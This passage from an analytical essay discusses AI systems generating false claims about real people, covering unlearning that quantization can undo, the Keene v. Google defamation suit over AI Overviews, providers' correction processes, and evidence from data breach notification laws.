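*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each weight of Llama 3.1 8B by about 0.000001, while the rounding bins are about 0.00084 wide, so only about one weight in 840 would move to a different bin. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which rounding restored up to 83% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In its own tests, knowledge returned with every method that gradually adjusted the weights.

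A provider could therefore test a model, find that it no longer produces a claim, and then release a rounded version that does. *DurableUn* (2026) warns that current tests can certify a model as compliant with privacy law when the version people use is not. Testing the rounded version would reveal the problem.

Newer unlearning methods lose less of their effect when a model's weights are rounded. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on a benchmark where models have to forget news articles or books. After 4-bit rounding, the score for remaining knowledge, where lower is better, rose from about 19 to 29 for the news and fell from about 31 to 25 for the books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports that forgetting holds up substantially better after rounding.

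Even a method that fully survived rounding would be hard to apply to many false claims about people. These experiments begin with a known set of text to forget, but there was probably no article stating that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons. In Bernklau's case the text exists and is true, so making the model forget his articles would remove information about his real career and could even make it guess more about him. Magnussen and Böhme consider wrong facts and outdated information relatively straightforward to remove, but consider errors of role, relation or identity harder.

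One proposal is to penalise wrong answers about people more heavily during training. Another is to train models to refuse questions about people who are not famous. Either could protect people who never discover or complain about a claim, though refusals would also withhold true information.

#### People who have already read the claim

None of these changes helps with a landlord who read the claim last month. A provider that stores conversations could send a correction to the users who received the claim, as noyb wants OpenAI to do in Holmen's case. Unlike a notice to the affected person, this correction would reveal nothing about who had asked.

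A correction can't reach people who used the chatbot without an account, or anyone who got the claim from a user. It may also only partly persuade the people who read it. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 experiments with 6,527 participants and found that correcting misinformation reduced but did not eliminate its influence on people's reasoning.

### *Keene v. Google*

James Keene's lawsuit alleges that a company admitted its errors and still repeated them. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He agreed to gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. Hall was convicted, and the authorities expunged Keene's conviction. Keene's memoir became the television series *Black Bird*.

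Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the court's summary of the first false statements, and Bot Mutiny describes the later ones. All the entries below are allegations.

| Date | What Google's AI Overviews stated about Keene |
|---|---|
| 24 to 30 May 2025 | He was serving life without parole for multiple convictions, and later for the murders of three women |
| By 27 June 2025 | He was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
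| 15 June 2026 | The Butner claim again |
| 8 July 2026 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September 2026 | He was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| 28 September 2026 | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

The 2025 statements appeared when people searched for Keene's net worth or asked whether he was still alive. Hall, who is in prison at Butner, is apparently the one serving the life sentence. The Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements, so Keene had no source to correct. Family members, friends and acquaintances saw the first two statements.

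Keene complained on 27 May, 31 May and after 27 June 2025. He says Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. He sued, and the case moved to federal court in Chicago that September.

On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene proceed over the life-sentence claims but not over the statement that he had been convicted of drug trafficking. Google argued that the Overviews were not statements of fact because of its standard warning about mistakes. Keene's lawyers had run test searches that showed no such warning, and Durkin said he could not settle that dispute at this stage. He rejected the argument that a link to an accurate page cures a false summary.

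Durkin distinguished the case from Mark Walters's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which a journalist had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's answer. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for facts and may have no reason to open the Wikipedia page.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. If its dates are right, the Butner claim returned almost a year after he complained about it, and the last two statements appeared 13 and 14 days after the ruling. They also show that a narrow filter for him would be hard to design. One that removed any mention of a life sentence would not have caught the word "kingpin". The statement of 28 September mixes a real ten-year sentence with a weapons offence that Keene says he was never charged with.

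Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. He argues that Google's failure to fix the problem over 17 months shows it. His complaint gives two different sums of money, at least $2.5 million in one place and "$250.000.000" in another. Google had not responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-October.

Whatever the court decides, notice would have added little for Keene after May 2025 because he already knew about the claims. He told Google about them, apparently within days, but did not get a lasting correction.

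### How providers handle complaints

In 2025, OpenAI's privacy policy let people request corrections through a web portal or by email. OpenAI warned that it might not be able to correct every inaccuracy, and offered to remove the person's information from ChatGPT's output instead. On the removal form, it asked for the prompts that had produced the information, with screenshots as evidence. Google asks people who file a legal complaint to identify the text and explain why they consider it unlawful. Users can also mark an answer as bad, but that does not entitle them to a reply.

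These requirements create a problem for notices that protect users' privacy. If Laura's notice states only that a system accused her of theft, she can't supply the prompt. The provider could give her a reference number and accept it instead of a prompt and a screenshot.

In Europe, a provider normally has a month to answer a request for rectification, can take two more if the request is complex, and may refuse it. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish how many complaints about false generated claims it receives, how quickly it acts or how often corrections last. California requires businesses that handle the data of at least ten million residents to publish yearly totals and average response times for correction requests, but they don't have to count false accusations separately from minor errors such as misspelt addresses.

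The cases give only a rough idea of the range of outcomes. In Munich, the wording had changed by the time of the hearing, 80 days after the publishers' letter. The doctor in Aachen had to get a court order, which took 27 days from his first complaint. Google quickly fixed the error about the Sydney illustrator. Bernklau's first correction lasted three days.

The time until a claim first disappears is therefore a poor measure of success. Someone also has to check whether it comes back, and, as in a self-audit, a few answers without it prove little. Even if 100 answers in a row omit the claim, it could still appear in up to about 3% of answers, at 95% confidence. At 50 questions a year, that rate would expose one or two new readers to the claim annually. The provider can do this checking more easily than Laura and could repeat it whenever it updates the model.

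### Whether breach notices reduced identity theft

Data breach notices provide some evidence on whether telling people helps when what happened can't be undone. American states began requiring these notices at different times, starting with California in 2003. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect on identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009. After accounting for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

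The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, put the reduction at just under 2%. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) covered 2005 to 2017 and found only a slight reduction. Identity theft reports are also an imperfect measure, because many victims never report the crime and a notice may prompt some to do so.

Data breach notification laws may lead people who receive a notice to protect themselves, and may lead companies to improve their security to avoid having to send one. If companies' behaviour explains most of the laws' effect, a duty to notify people about AI claims might reduce errors even if recipients ignored the notices.

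Self-protection is less promising for AI claims than for data breaches. After a breach, an American can freeze their credit file for free, which makes it much harder for a thief to open an account in their name, but nobody can freeze what chatbots generate about them. However, a notice about an AI claim can report something a stranger has already read, while a breach notice warns of identity theft that may never happen.

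#### Alarmed or indifferent recipients

Critics worry that people will either panic over notices or ignore them, and there is evidence for the second concern. When Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed people breaches that had exposed their data, participants had not known about 74% of them. Companies may not have sent notices for all of these breaches, but many people probably overlooked the ones they received.

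People seem more willing to act when a notice offers something easy to do. In a RAND survey by Ablon and colleagues (2016), 62% of people who remembered a recent breach notice said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. In the 1992 study, only 7.8% of refused borrowers asked for their credit report. The comparison is imperfect because the RAND figure leaves out people who received a notice but forgot it.

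Alarm is a more serious concern for AI claims than for most breaches. In an interview quoted by Futurism, Bernklau described a "mixture of shock, horror, and disbelieving laughter". A notice that a chatbot has called someone a child abuser would frighten most people, and it might be pointless if the provider found the claim in its own tests and no user ever saw it. The provider could fix such a claim without notifying the person. If it can't, it should at least tell the person in the notice whether anyone is known to have received the claim.

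### Answering a claim that stays up

A person can answer a false claim even if the provider never removes it. The First Nation that cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert apologised to him once it learned of the mistake. The woman from the mothers' group asked Robby Starbuck for permission to put an "embarrassing question" to him, according to the complaint as quoted by Reason (2025). Both men could reply only because someone raised the claim with them.

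Explaining that a claim is false doesn't always keep a customer. One of Wolf River Electric's customers cancelled even after the chief executive told them the claims were false. A customer may believe the explanation and still prefer a company that hasn't faced such claims.

In Walters's case, the court noted that his radio audience gave him public channels for countering false statements, according to Loeb & Loeb. Laura has no audience. She needs to convince only the one landlord who has read the claim, but she doesn't know which one it is. If she applies for ten flats, telling all ten landlords would introduce the accusation to nine who had never heard it.

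She would do better to prepare her evidence and use it if a landlord asks or withdraws an offer. In England she can buy a basic criminal record certificate for about £20 to show that she has no unspent convictions. No certificate can prove that someone never harassed a colleague, but a provider could issue a signed statement that its system generated the claim and that it knows of no source for it. Keene says Google's apologies to him were private. A letter he could show to a publisher or producer would have been more useful, though Google's lawyers might well advise against writing one.

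Rebuttal works best before the reader has decided. If an asylum applicant saw the Home Office's summary before the caseworker did, the applicant could point out that it omitted a threat, and only that one document would need correcting.
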